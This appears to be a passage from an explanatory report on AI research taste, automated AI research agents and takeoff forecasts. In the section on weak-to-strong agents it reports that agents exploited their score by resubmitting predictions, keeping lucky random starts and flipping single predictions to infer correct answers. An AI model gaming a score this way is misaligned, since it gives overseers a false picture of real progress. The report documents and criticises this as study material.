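The three-month doubling time is uncertain for other reasons. It could be too optimistic if models have gained mainly from easy kinds of optimization and will need new ideas to keep improving, or if they are improving more slowly at choosing problems than at the skills tested. It could be too pessimistic if labs have not yet trained models directly for experimental taste, or if models are improving even faster at using many chips in parallel. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so forecasters who use the trend as an input cannot assume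 that the effects cancel out.

### Second-guessing researchers in the middle of a project

Research inside a company often has no score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task that does have one, in which the company gave its models code for training a small network and asked them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code is, but the models and the person are compared on the same code.

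To study work without a fixed target, Anthropic looked at its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, in which they investigated open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. The team found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that temporarily led the work astray. It showed various models only what had happened before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

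The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, at 51% of these moments. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%.

These figures do not mean that the models choose better than researchers, because the team had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher chose badly. A person looking back at someone else's worst decisions could also do better than 50%. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that these two kinds of moment were the only ones, and let d be the share of detours. A model that wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time elsewhere wins half of all comparisons only if

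$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d) = 0.5$$

which gives d ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to go astray in about two out of three decisions before this model was their equal. Real sessions also contain many decisions that are neither detours nor strong moves, so this is only a rough guide.

The judge is another weak point. It is shown that the researcher's step led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. It is also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so it could favour their writing style. The low figure for strong moves shows that it does not always prefer the model's suggestion, but hindsight could also explain that figure, since the judge was shown that the researcher's step had worked.

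The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments and scored by the same kind of judge. If the two results were independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 30. A lab could get a more direct answer by continuing some sessions from the model's suggestion and others from the researcher's, then comparing how long it takes to find the problem in each group.

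### Agents that run a whole project

In April 2026 a team at Anthropic went further and gave agents an open research problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this, in which a weak language model acts as teacher for a stronger one. The teacher labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the goal is to train the student to do as well as if the labels had been correct. The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

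$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

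Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps, and reached 0.68. The team had expected several of the successful directions to fail, which is further evidence that experts are poor at predicting results from descriptions.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. The researchers were adapting published methods, while the agents were free to combine methods and invent new ones, and nine agents could try far more variants in five days than two people could in seven. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random starts, kept the luckiest and used the resulting model to train the next one. Others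 worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, which show what can go wrong when a capable agent pursues a score that only partly captures what people want.

The team also tried two of the methods on new tasks, checking solutions in mathematics and in programming. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only one way of getting it. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with. Narang, Fedus and colleagues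 had found much the same about human ideas for improving the Transformer.

People still selected the problem, built the data sets and defined the measure of success. In the main experiment, they also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents made slower progress, ended with a lower score and soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions.

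The directions helped only when they were vague. When Claude wrote a large set of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work and committing to them wasted compute. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. When they could organise the work themselves, they tested an idea's main assumption with an experiment that used little compute before starting full training, which fits Sourbut's account of taste as a feel for the value of information.

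The team preferred such agents to programs that only mutate the highest-scoring ideas. A program that receives only a bad score may drop a whole approach, while an agent can read the training records, notice that the gradients exploded, change a setting and try again. Knowing what to change after a failure is one sign of understanding, and someone who only judges finished proposals has no chance to show it.

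### Newer agents and human ideas

A more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8 on a broader set of problems. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It tried to improve the model's results on several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. Using several benchmarks makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in one of them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations, for example.

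The agents found improvements for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one they had trained. These methods transferred better than those from the weak-to-strong project, though a model 4.7 times as large can still be far smaller than the ones companies sell.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones. But eight hours is a short time for a person to learn a problem, and the agents' best methods were selected from many attempts. The result is therefore better evidence of what a lab gets for its money than of whether researchers or agents make better individual choices.

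In another experiment, the agents started from the researchers' ideas instead of their own, and their results did not improve. Directions from people had helped a good deal in the earlier project, but those directions were vague and each agent received a different one, so they may have helped mainly by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues consider it debatable whether such research needs taste "or just diversity".

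## Whether more experiments can replace better-chosen ones

If diversity is enough, an automated researcher could make up for a lack of taste by running more experiments, though volume alone has diminishing returns. If gains are normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, the best of 10,000 random ideas beats the mean by 3.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. Running a hundred times as many experiments increases that margin by only about half. A search that builds each experiment on its last success can get much further, because small gains add up.

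### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy released a very simple search of this kind, called autoresearch, in March 2026. A language model agent works on a script that trains a small language model. It may not change a second file, which contains the scoring code, and it takes its instructions from a third, a page of ordinary text called program.md. The agent repeats five steps:

1. Read the instructions and think of a change, such as a deeper network.
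2. Edit the training script.
3. Train the model for exactly five minutes on one chip.
4. Measure how well it predicts new text, in bits per byte (lower is better).
5. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

According to programmerraja in *Autoresearch*, one cycle takes five to seven minutes, so the agent can run more than 200 experiments a day. Because the training time is fixed, a change that makes each step run faster can help as much as one that makes the model learn more from each step.

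*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days. About 20 of them worked and could be combined, cutting the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself.

A rule that keeps every improvement also keeps some lucky results. If 700 changes had no effect and the scores varied only by chance, the first would beat the starting score with probability 1/2, the second would beat both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. The loop would keep about

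$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{701} \approx 6$$

useless changes. Cunningham and Shetty mention that the changes that "worked" even included new random seeds. But Karpathy found that the improvements added up when he used them in nanochat, his language model project, so most of them were probably real.

### How much judgment the loop contains

Autoresearch runs on guided trial and error. Karpathy wrote a good initial training script and chose the score and the time limit, and the language model's proposals draw on published research. Users also guide the search through the instructions in program.md. According to the project's description, as reproduced in The Daily Compress (2026), they "program" this file instead of editing the code, and are expected to look for the instructions that produce the fastest progress.

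Replacing the proposals can show how much they matter. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* gave several methods 24 hours of training time each on Karpathy's task, with three repeats. Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, while one agent could rewrite the whole script, as in autoresearch. The starting script scored about 0.991.

| Method | Average best score | Trials | Trials that ran out of memory |
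|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 568 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 336 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the script | 0.9770 | 302 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 317 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 340 | 17% |

TPE and CMA-ES are classical algorithms that use the results of earlier trials to estimate which settings will work well. Random search ignores those results, and its extra trials did not make up for this. It ran the most trials, partly because failed runs end quickly, but achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement.

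Opus 4.6 and TPE were practically tied, since their scores differed by much less than repeated runs of either method did. On this task, a program that learns from a few hundred results can match a language model that uses its knowledge of the field. But people had chosen the range of values for each hyperparameter, which ruled out many bad settings in advance.

The winning hybrid let Opus 4.6 replace the algorithm's suggestion in 30% of trials. In a similar hybrid with a smaller language model, the model changed a batch size of 133,143 to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. But when that model controlled 80% of trials, the score was hardly better than the starting script's. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also found CMA-ES slightly ahead on average when the settings were continuous numbers, because it discovered unusual combinations a language model was unlikely to suggest.

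A long search can also produce judgment. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent tuning a small language model wrote down 31 lessons from its own runs, for example that extra training steps helped more than a larger model at that compute budget. Many of the lessons give the best value of a setting, such as nine layers, for one set-up. But a few are more general, such as using less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) when training for more steps.

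### Drift towards small refinements

A search loop that keeps only immediate improvements can easily get stuck making small adjustments to its current best version. A new method often needs its own learning rate and other settings before it works well, so its first trial may score worse than a design tuned over hundreds of trials. The loop then discards the method, whereas a small change to a constant can improve the score on its first trial and be kept.

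Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe this problem in their ICML workshop paper *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026). In their own earlier loop, which trained a simulated four-legged robot to find its way around obstacles, the agent's choices drifted towards refining the best configuration so far.

Their new system requires the agent to record a prediction before each experiment, and the result that would refute it, on a card where neither can be changed afterwards. In one case the agent predicted a gain of at least 3 points, and when the gain was 2.6, the system recorded the prediction as false. Autoresearch would have kept the change. The team also restricted most helper agents to mechanical work and sent questions about research direction to kkanbu, a program that answers from a stored map of one researcher's preferences.

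Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research. Neither version drifted, and each version's experiments refuted about three-quarters of its predictions. The version without kkanbu trained the best robot controller, which scored 90.96, compared with 88.48 for the other version's best. Only the version with kkanbu tried to improve a controller after training. It added a collision filter that raised one controller's score from 87.54 to 92.43, though the team had picked the best of five filter settings using the same test.

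The stored preferences seem to have influenced where the system searched more than how well it scored. They also helped it carry lessons between projects. Without kkanbu, the system discovered the same weakness in the training demonstrations separately in seven lines of research before fixing it in one of them. But a different researcher ran each version, which could explain some of the differences. Both versions used the cards, so the claim that the cards prevent drift rests on an informal comparison with the earlier loop.

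Drift may not be inevitable, even in a plain loop. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), an agent told to behave like a careful experimentalist first enlarged an ordinary network, then added a sparse memory, and then shrank the rest of the network to leave more of the training budget for the memory. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that every model tested proposed many changes to algorithms as well as hyperparameters. A loop's instructions and its rule for keeping changes may matter as much as the model's ideas.

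### Successive halving

A lab can afford more experiments if most of them are short. Successive halving trains many settings briefly, drops the worst and spends more on the rest. Despite the name, a common version keeps the best third. Suppose there are 81 settings and a full training run takes 81 units of compute:

| Round | Settings | Units per setting | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
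| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search uses 405 units, while training every setting fully would use 81 × 81 = 6,561, about 16 times as much. If the lab can resume runs instead of restarting them each round, the search uses only 297. The advantage grows with the number of settings. With 729 settings and full runs of 729 units, training them all would take about 104 times as many units as the search.

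Successive halving drops unpromising options as an experienced researcher does, but it uses short tests instead of intuition. It works when the early ranking resembles the final one. Short tests can reveal a lot. In the study by Foster and colleagues, five minutes of pilot experiments gave the models most of the benefit of four hours.

Dropping the worst settings early fails when a good setting starts slowly. Suppose setting A has a loss of 3.0 + 1.0/t after t units of training, and setting B has a loss of 2.8 + 1.5/t. After one unit, A is ahead, with a loss of 4.0 against 4.3. B would overtake A after 2.5 units and finish at 2.82 against 3.01. But if only the best 27 of the 81 settings continue past the first unit, and at least 27 do as well as A, the search drops B before it can overtake A.

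Many recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, when the loss often drops quickly, so the results of a run stopped early can be misleading. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents in a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. One of them, Codex, sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. The agents also tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate. The company suspects that this led them to reject good ideas too early, such as the related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP. In a later round, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network.

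Rankings can also change with the size of the model. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Tests on small models would undervalue these innovations. HyperBand, the algorithm behind PriorBand, reduces the risk from short tests by repeating successive halving with different starting budgets, but it cannot correct for a difference that appears only in models larger than any the lab has tested.

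### The apple-picking model

More trials help only with ideas that the searcher can come up with. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare AI agents to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the share left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining improvements. The first term covers improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

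To see what this implies, let agents be able to reach half of the improvements and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.5 per $1,000, the shares found are:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 46% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

Agents are ahead at first, but doubling their budget from $10,000 to $20,000 brings almost nothing. A lab should use agents until another dollar spent on people would find just as much, which happens at

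$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A - r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

In the example this is about $2,800, and the lab should spend anything beyond that on people. The model also implies that a second agent adds much less than a second person, because it can reach only the same improvements as the first agent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate an agent's contribution in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

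The paper distinguishes shallow ideas from deep ones. Lowering a cap on the trained model's outputs from 30 to 15 is shallow, while the optimizer Muon, which came from original research and cut training time by 21%, is deep. The paper's equations, however, treat any improvement that agents can find as shallow. Its mathematical model therefore describes what happens when agents can find only some improvements, but does not explain why they miss the others. It also omits that a deep idea can create new shallow ones, as when a new optimizer gives agents more settings to tune.

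In a second version of the model, improvements to AI increase the next generation's reach:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \beta \max(0,\; a_t - \bar{a})$$

The harvest so far is a_t, ā is the minimum harvest needed to build a useful agent, and β is the reach gained from each further unit of harvest. Progress sustains itself without people if f(λ)β > 1, where f(λ) is the density of improvements at the edge of the agents' current reach. This means a small increase in reach must yield enough improvements to raise the next generation's reach by more than the original increase. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept.

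### Which ideas drove progress on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest Prime Intellect's agents took part in, has a public record of such improvements. On its main track, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR sorted the records by how obvious their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for about a 21-fold speedup, out of a total of 31-fold. Since speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs such as Muon account for only about 1.5-fold (31/21). Ideas imported from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold.

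These figures suggest that a searcher without much insight could have made most of the progress, but they leave out insight that came from outside the contest. One record was 30% faster largely because the contestant switched to FlexAttention, a new software library. That was a shallow change for the contestant, but building the library took sophisticated work. Contestants also ran out of easy imports, and a third of the later records were inventions, compared with only one of the first 20. The classification is one person's judgment, made with an AI system's help, and the list of records omits failed ideas.

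In July, METR (2026) tested how much agents could improve on the record from March. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. In retests, Claude Opus 4.8's changes made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5's about 1% faster. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different values of a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he would have accepted about 70% of them.

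Two of the most successful human contributors, with 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." People also relied on trial and error, but one contributor succeeded with far fewer than 650 trials. With almost no theory, this contributor tried some 30 ideas in about three days, and one idea, a new attention mechanism, made training 3.1% faster.

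METR estimates that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, so people could have matched Opus 4.8 for roughly $3,750. This estimate is very uncertain and excludes much of the time people spent thinking about ideas. METR also considers its set-up for the agents inefficient, and newer models choose experiments better. Agents can sometimes make progress without hundreds of trials. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system improved an earlier record by 1.6% in eight iterations, by making the program use the chips' memory more efficiently.

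Prime Intellect gave its agents far more compute on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. In about 10,000 runs, they lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, mainly by tuning and combining methods people had published. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models on the same track without internet access. The models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, though no model found a fundamentally new method. METR's agents made much less progress, but they started at the record, where fewer easy improvements remained. The apple-picking model predicts this difference.

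Prime Intellect also compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, and their ranking barely changed, so the best models had not won just by running more trials. They repeated borderline results, returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. A loop that keeps only immediate improvements would miss such pairs. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 43 steps apart after 100 experiments, so small differences in rank mean little.

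### When quantity is enough

Running more experiments works best when each one is cheap. At $3 per H100 hour, a five-minute run costs 25 cents. By the earlier arithmetic, a judge whose predictions correlate with results at 0.7 is worth about 16 random runs, or $4 of compute. If one run costs $10 million, the same judge saves about $150 million.

The length of each run also matters. In Karpathy's experiment, about one in 35 changes helped. With five-minute runs, that is one useful change about every three hours. If each run filled a cluster for three months, the same success rate would produce one about every nine years. Companies avoid this wait by testing most ideas on small models.

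A search also needs a score that measures what people want. The automated weak-to-strong researchers found ways to exploit their score, and more trials give agents more chances to find such exploits. Without a score, an agent can still produce more results, but someone has to judge which of them are progress.

Judgment can still be useful when trials take little compute and are clearly scored. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) argues that intelligence could help a great deal if good ideas follow a pattern, but that only testing counts if their quality is random. Good ideas for improving small language models seem to follow a pattern, since TPE did much better than random search by learning from its results, and adding a language model to CMA-ES helped further.

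A lab can sometimes study a problem with much less compute by finding a small experiment that predicts the result of a large run. Agents can then repeat the small experiment thousands of times. But someone has to choose that experiment well, and checking the choice takes at least a few large runs.

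## What research taste does to the pace of AI progress

The number of useful results a lab gets is the number of experiments it runs times the share that produce a useful result. AI agents that write code quickly let a lab run more experiments, but only until its chips are always busy. After that, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can get more useful results only by raising the share of experiments that produce them.

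Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100 hours a month, an average experiment takes 100 of them, and 4% of experiments lead to an improvement. The chips could run 100 experiments a month, but the researchers have time to prepare only 50, so the lab gets 2 improvements. Coding agents that make preparation ten times as fast would let the researchers prepare 500, but the chips could still run only 100, so the lab would get 4 improvements, and even faster coding would add nothing. If better taste then raised the success rate from 4% to 8%, the lab would get 8 improvements, the same as if it had twice as many chips.

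A lab with plenty of AI labour could get around the limit by using smaller experiments or moving to research that needs less compute. Taste is also limited, because the share cannot rise above 100%. In this example, taste could multiply the number of improvements by at most 25, and any further gain would have to come from larger improvements.

Even when compute is plentiful, people's time may limit the gains from faster coding. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit, even if output is measured in code. If coding used to take half the time on every project, instant coding would double the number of projects.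 Eight times as much code would then mean at least four times as much code per project, which is much less impressive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues quantify research taste in their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will improve afterwards. In the first stage, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which they define as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Along the way, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

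Taste in this model is the value a researcher gets out of each experiment. The best researcher at a company has 3.7 times the taste of the median one and stands about three standard deviations above the median. If taste grows by the same factor with every standard deviation z, then

$$\text{taste}(z) = 3.7^{\,z/3} \approx 1.55^{\,z}$$

relative to the median researcher. Someone at the 90th percentile, 1.28 standard deviations up, would have about 1.75 times the median researcher's taste.

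The estimate of the gap in taste between median and top researchers comes from a survey of 12 people. Their answers fit steady growth fairly well, since taste rose about as much per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. But the answers are opinions about how good researchers are, and nobody checked them against experimental results.

The forecast depends even more on how taste grows above the human range. At nine standard deviations above the median, the formula gives 3.7³, or about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The model caps taste, so growth eventually falls below this curve, but the curve approximates the model well near the human range.

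One objection is that the evidence stops at three standard deviations, and growth that is steady up to that point could flatten soon afterwards. The gain from choosing well among a given set of ideas is also limited. By the earlier arithmetic, matching a perfect judge's pick from 100 ideas takes only about six times as many random runs as matching the pick of a judge with a correlation of 0.7. With 1,000 ideas, the factor is about 20. Very large gains in taste would therefore have to come partly from having more ideas or better ones.

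But the curve could also get steeper. The best human researcher competes with others who are nearly as good and will find many of the same ideas. An AI system far ahead of everyone would easily find ideas that nobody before it could have had. If this effect is real, the gap between the best human researcher and the tenth best should already be larger than the formula predicts. Researchers could estimate that gap in a survey, but their answers would again be opinions.

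The model also treats a lab's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. In a lab of 1,000, three people with 3.7 times the median taste hardly change the average. But if those three decide what everyone else works on, their judgment matters much more than their share of the average. The average also leaves out the possibility that people and AI systems make different mistakes and so choose better together than either would alone.

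### Why high pay is weak evidence of a large gap

According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the most sought-after researchers at leading labs earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and possibly over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc in AI. These pay gaps might suggest that they are ten or a hundred times as good, which would make a factor of 3.7 look far too small.

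The economist Sherwin Rosen described how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. This "superstar effect" occurs when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people cannot easily replace that person. AI research meets both conditions. An improvement reaches everyone who uses a company's models, and a lab short of compute cannot make up for worse research choices by hiring more people. If a company has revenue of $20 billion a year and one researcher's choices raise it by 0.5%, that researcher is worth $100 million a year in revenue to the company.

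Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of them, while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring additional very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as productive, but the lab may have no other way to get the third insight.

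High pay can have causes other than ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Pay is therefore a poor measure of the gap in ability between researchers, though that gap may still be large.

The size of the gap matters for predicting how much AI would speed up research if it could imitate the best researchers. If they really were a hundred times as good as average researchers, simulating one would help far more than simulating an average one. In the example with ten experiments, the simulation would raise the number of insights from two to three. A thousand copies of it would still get three, because they would have the same taste and share the same ten experiments. Copies would help more if the lab had spare compute or could make them disagree in useful ways. Epoch AI doubts, however, that many people who expect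 an intelligence explosion base that view on researchers' pay.

### Takeoff driven by taste alone

In the fastest scenarios of the AI Futures Model, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last, purely because the AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity. Each doubling requires more research effort than the one before because ideas become harder to find, a quantitative counterpart to the complexity brake. But each doubling also improves the AI's taste, so it gets more out of every experiment. The singularity occurs only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

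Suppose that each doubling requires twice as much effort as the last and the first takes 12 months. If taste improves by a factor of 2.5 per doubling, the next two doublings take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If this trend continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, but in reality a ceiling would stop the process. If taste improves by a factor of only 1.6, the next two doublings take 15 and 19 months, and progress slows down unless the lab gets more compute. A modest difference in how fast taste improves can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

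Until recently, forecasters had to guess this rate. *TasteVal*, the benchmark in which models direct experiments that another model carries out, gives them a measurement. To use it, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply one doubling per 8 points or so. *TasteVal* reports what happens when the new estimate replaces that figure in 10,000 simulations:

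| Forecast | Kokotajlo's parameters | With the estimate from *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the recent rate of improvement continues throughout the simulations. They also assume that it holds for research at leading companies, where experiments use thousands of chips, although *TasteVal* measured it on tasks with one chip and quick, reliable scores. Finally, they assume that the parts of taste *TasteVal* does not measure, above all choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as the ability to choose experiments.

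The result could reverse depending on how quickly models get better at choosing problems. Suppose overall taste depends equally on choosing problems and choosing experiments, so that it grows at the average of their growth rates. If choosing problems improved at the old rate of one doubling per 15.7 points, overall taste would double every 7.1 points, only slightly faster than Kokotajlo assumed. If models did not improve at choosing problems, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than he assumed, so the chance of a taste-only singularity should fall below 51%.

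There is little evidence about which of these cases is closest to the truth. In the political science study by Hall and Myers, models had become much better at designing studies, but a human scholar still usually chose better questions. But when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5, compared with eight times when both could see their scores. Models therefore seem to have improved at least as fast when they had to work out what to measure, which is a part of research beyond choosing experiments, although somebody else had still chosen the problem.

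The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the rate in Kokotajlo's parameters, so the measurements are compatible with no change to the forecast. Kokotajlo trusts the model less to predict the speed of takeoff than to predict when AI will automate coding.

### When progress would sustain itself

The second forecast comes from economists. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could speed up its own development without any growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It might not happen even if AI did all the research, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

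Their main condition multiplies three quantities, each of which describes one step in a loop from better algorithms to more capable AI to more research and back to better algorithms:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have the resources for research. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

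Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. This gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09 per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the researchers probably overestimated the benefit. But the figure is an average over the whole period. If most of the benefit came with the last few points, the current value is higher, and they consider a self-sustaining acceleration possible in the near future.

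They leave research taste to future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn add it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental compute ln 2/4.6 ≈ 0.151 more productive. More capable AI also makes better researchers, and γ measures how much more research each unit of the compute that runs them does per point. With a share s_E of research spending going to experiments that AI directs and a share s_K to running AI researchers, the condition becomes

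$$0.151\,s_E + \gamma\,s_K > 0.154$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If AI does everything and spending is split evenly, γ only has to exceed 0.157. A value above about 0.21 is enough for almost any split, and most of the estimated range lies above that.

The result changes if people still do part of the research. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers, half to experiments and a sixth to AI researchers, γ would have to exceed 0.47, far above the estimated range. With a third going to people, no value in the range is high enough once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

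Older estimates suggest that companies were on the wrong side of this line. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures that put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, and experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But the balance is shifting quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

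Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that γ does not already include taste. If AI researchers do better work partly because they choose better experiments, the formula counts that gain twice. The rate is also uncertain. At one doubling per 8.8 points, the slow end of the interval, the contribution of taste falls from 0.151 to 0.079. With an even split and full automation, γ would then have to exceed 0.23, near the middle of its range.

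### Whether judgment will remain the bottleneck

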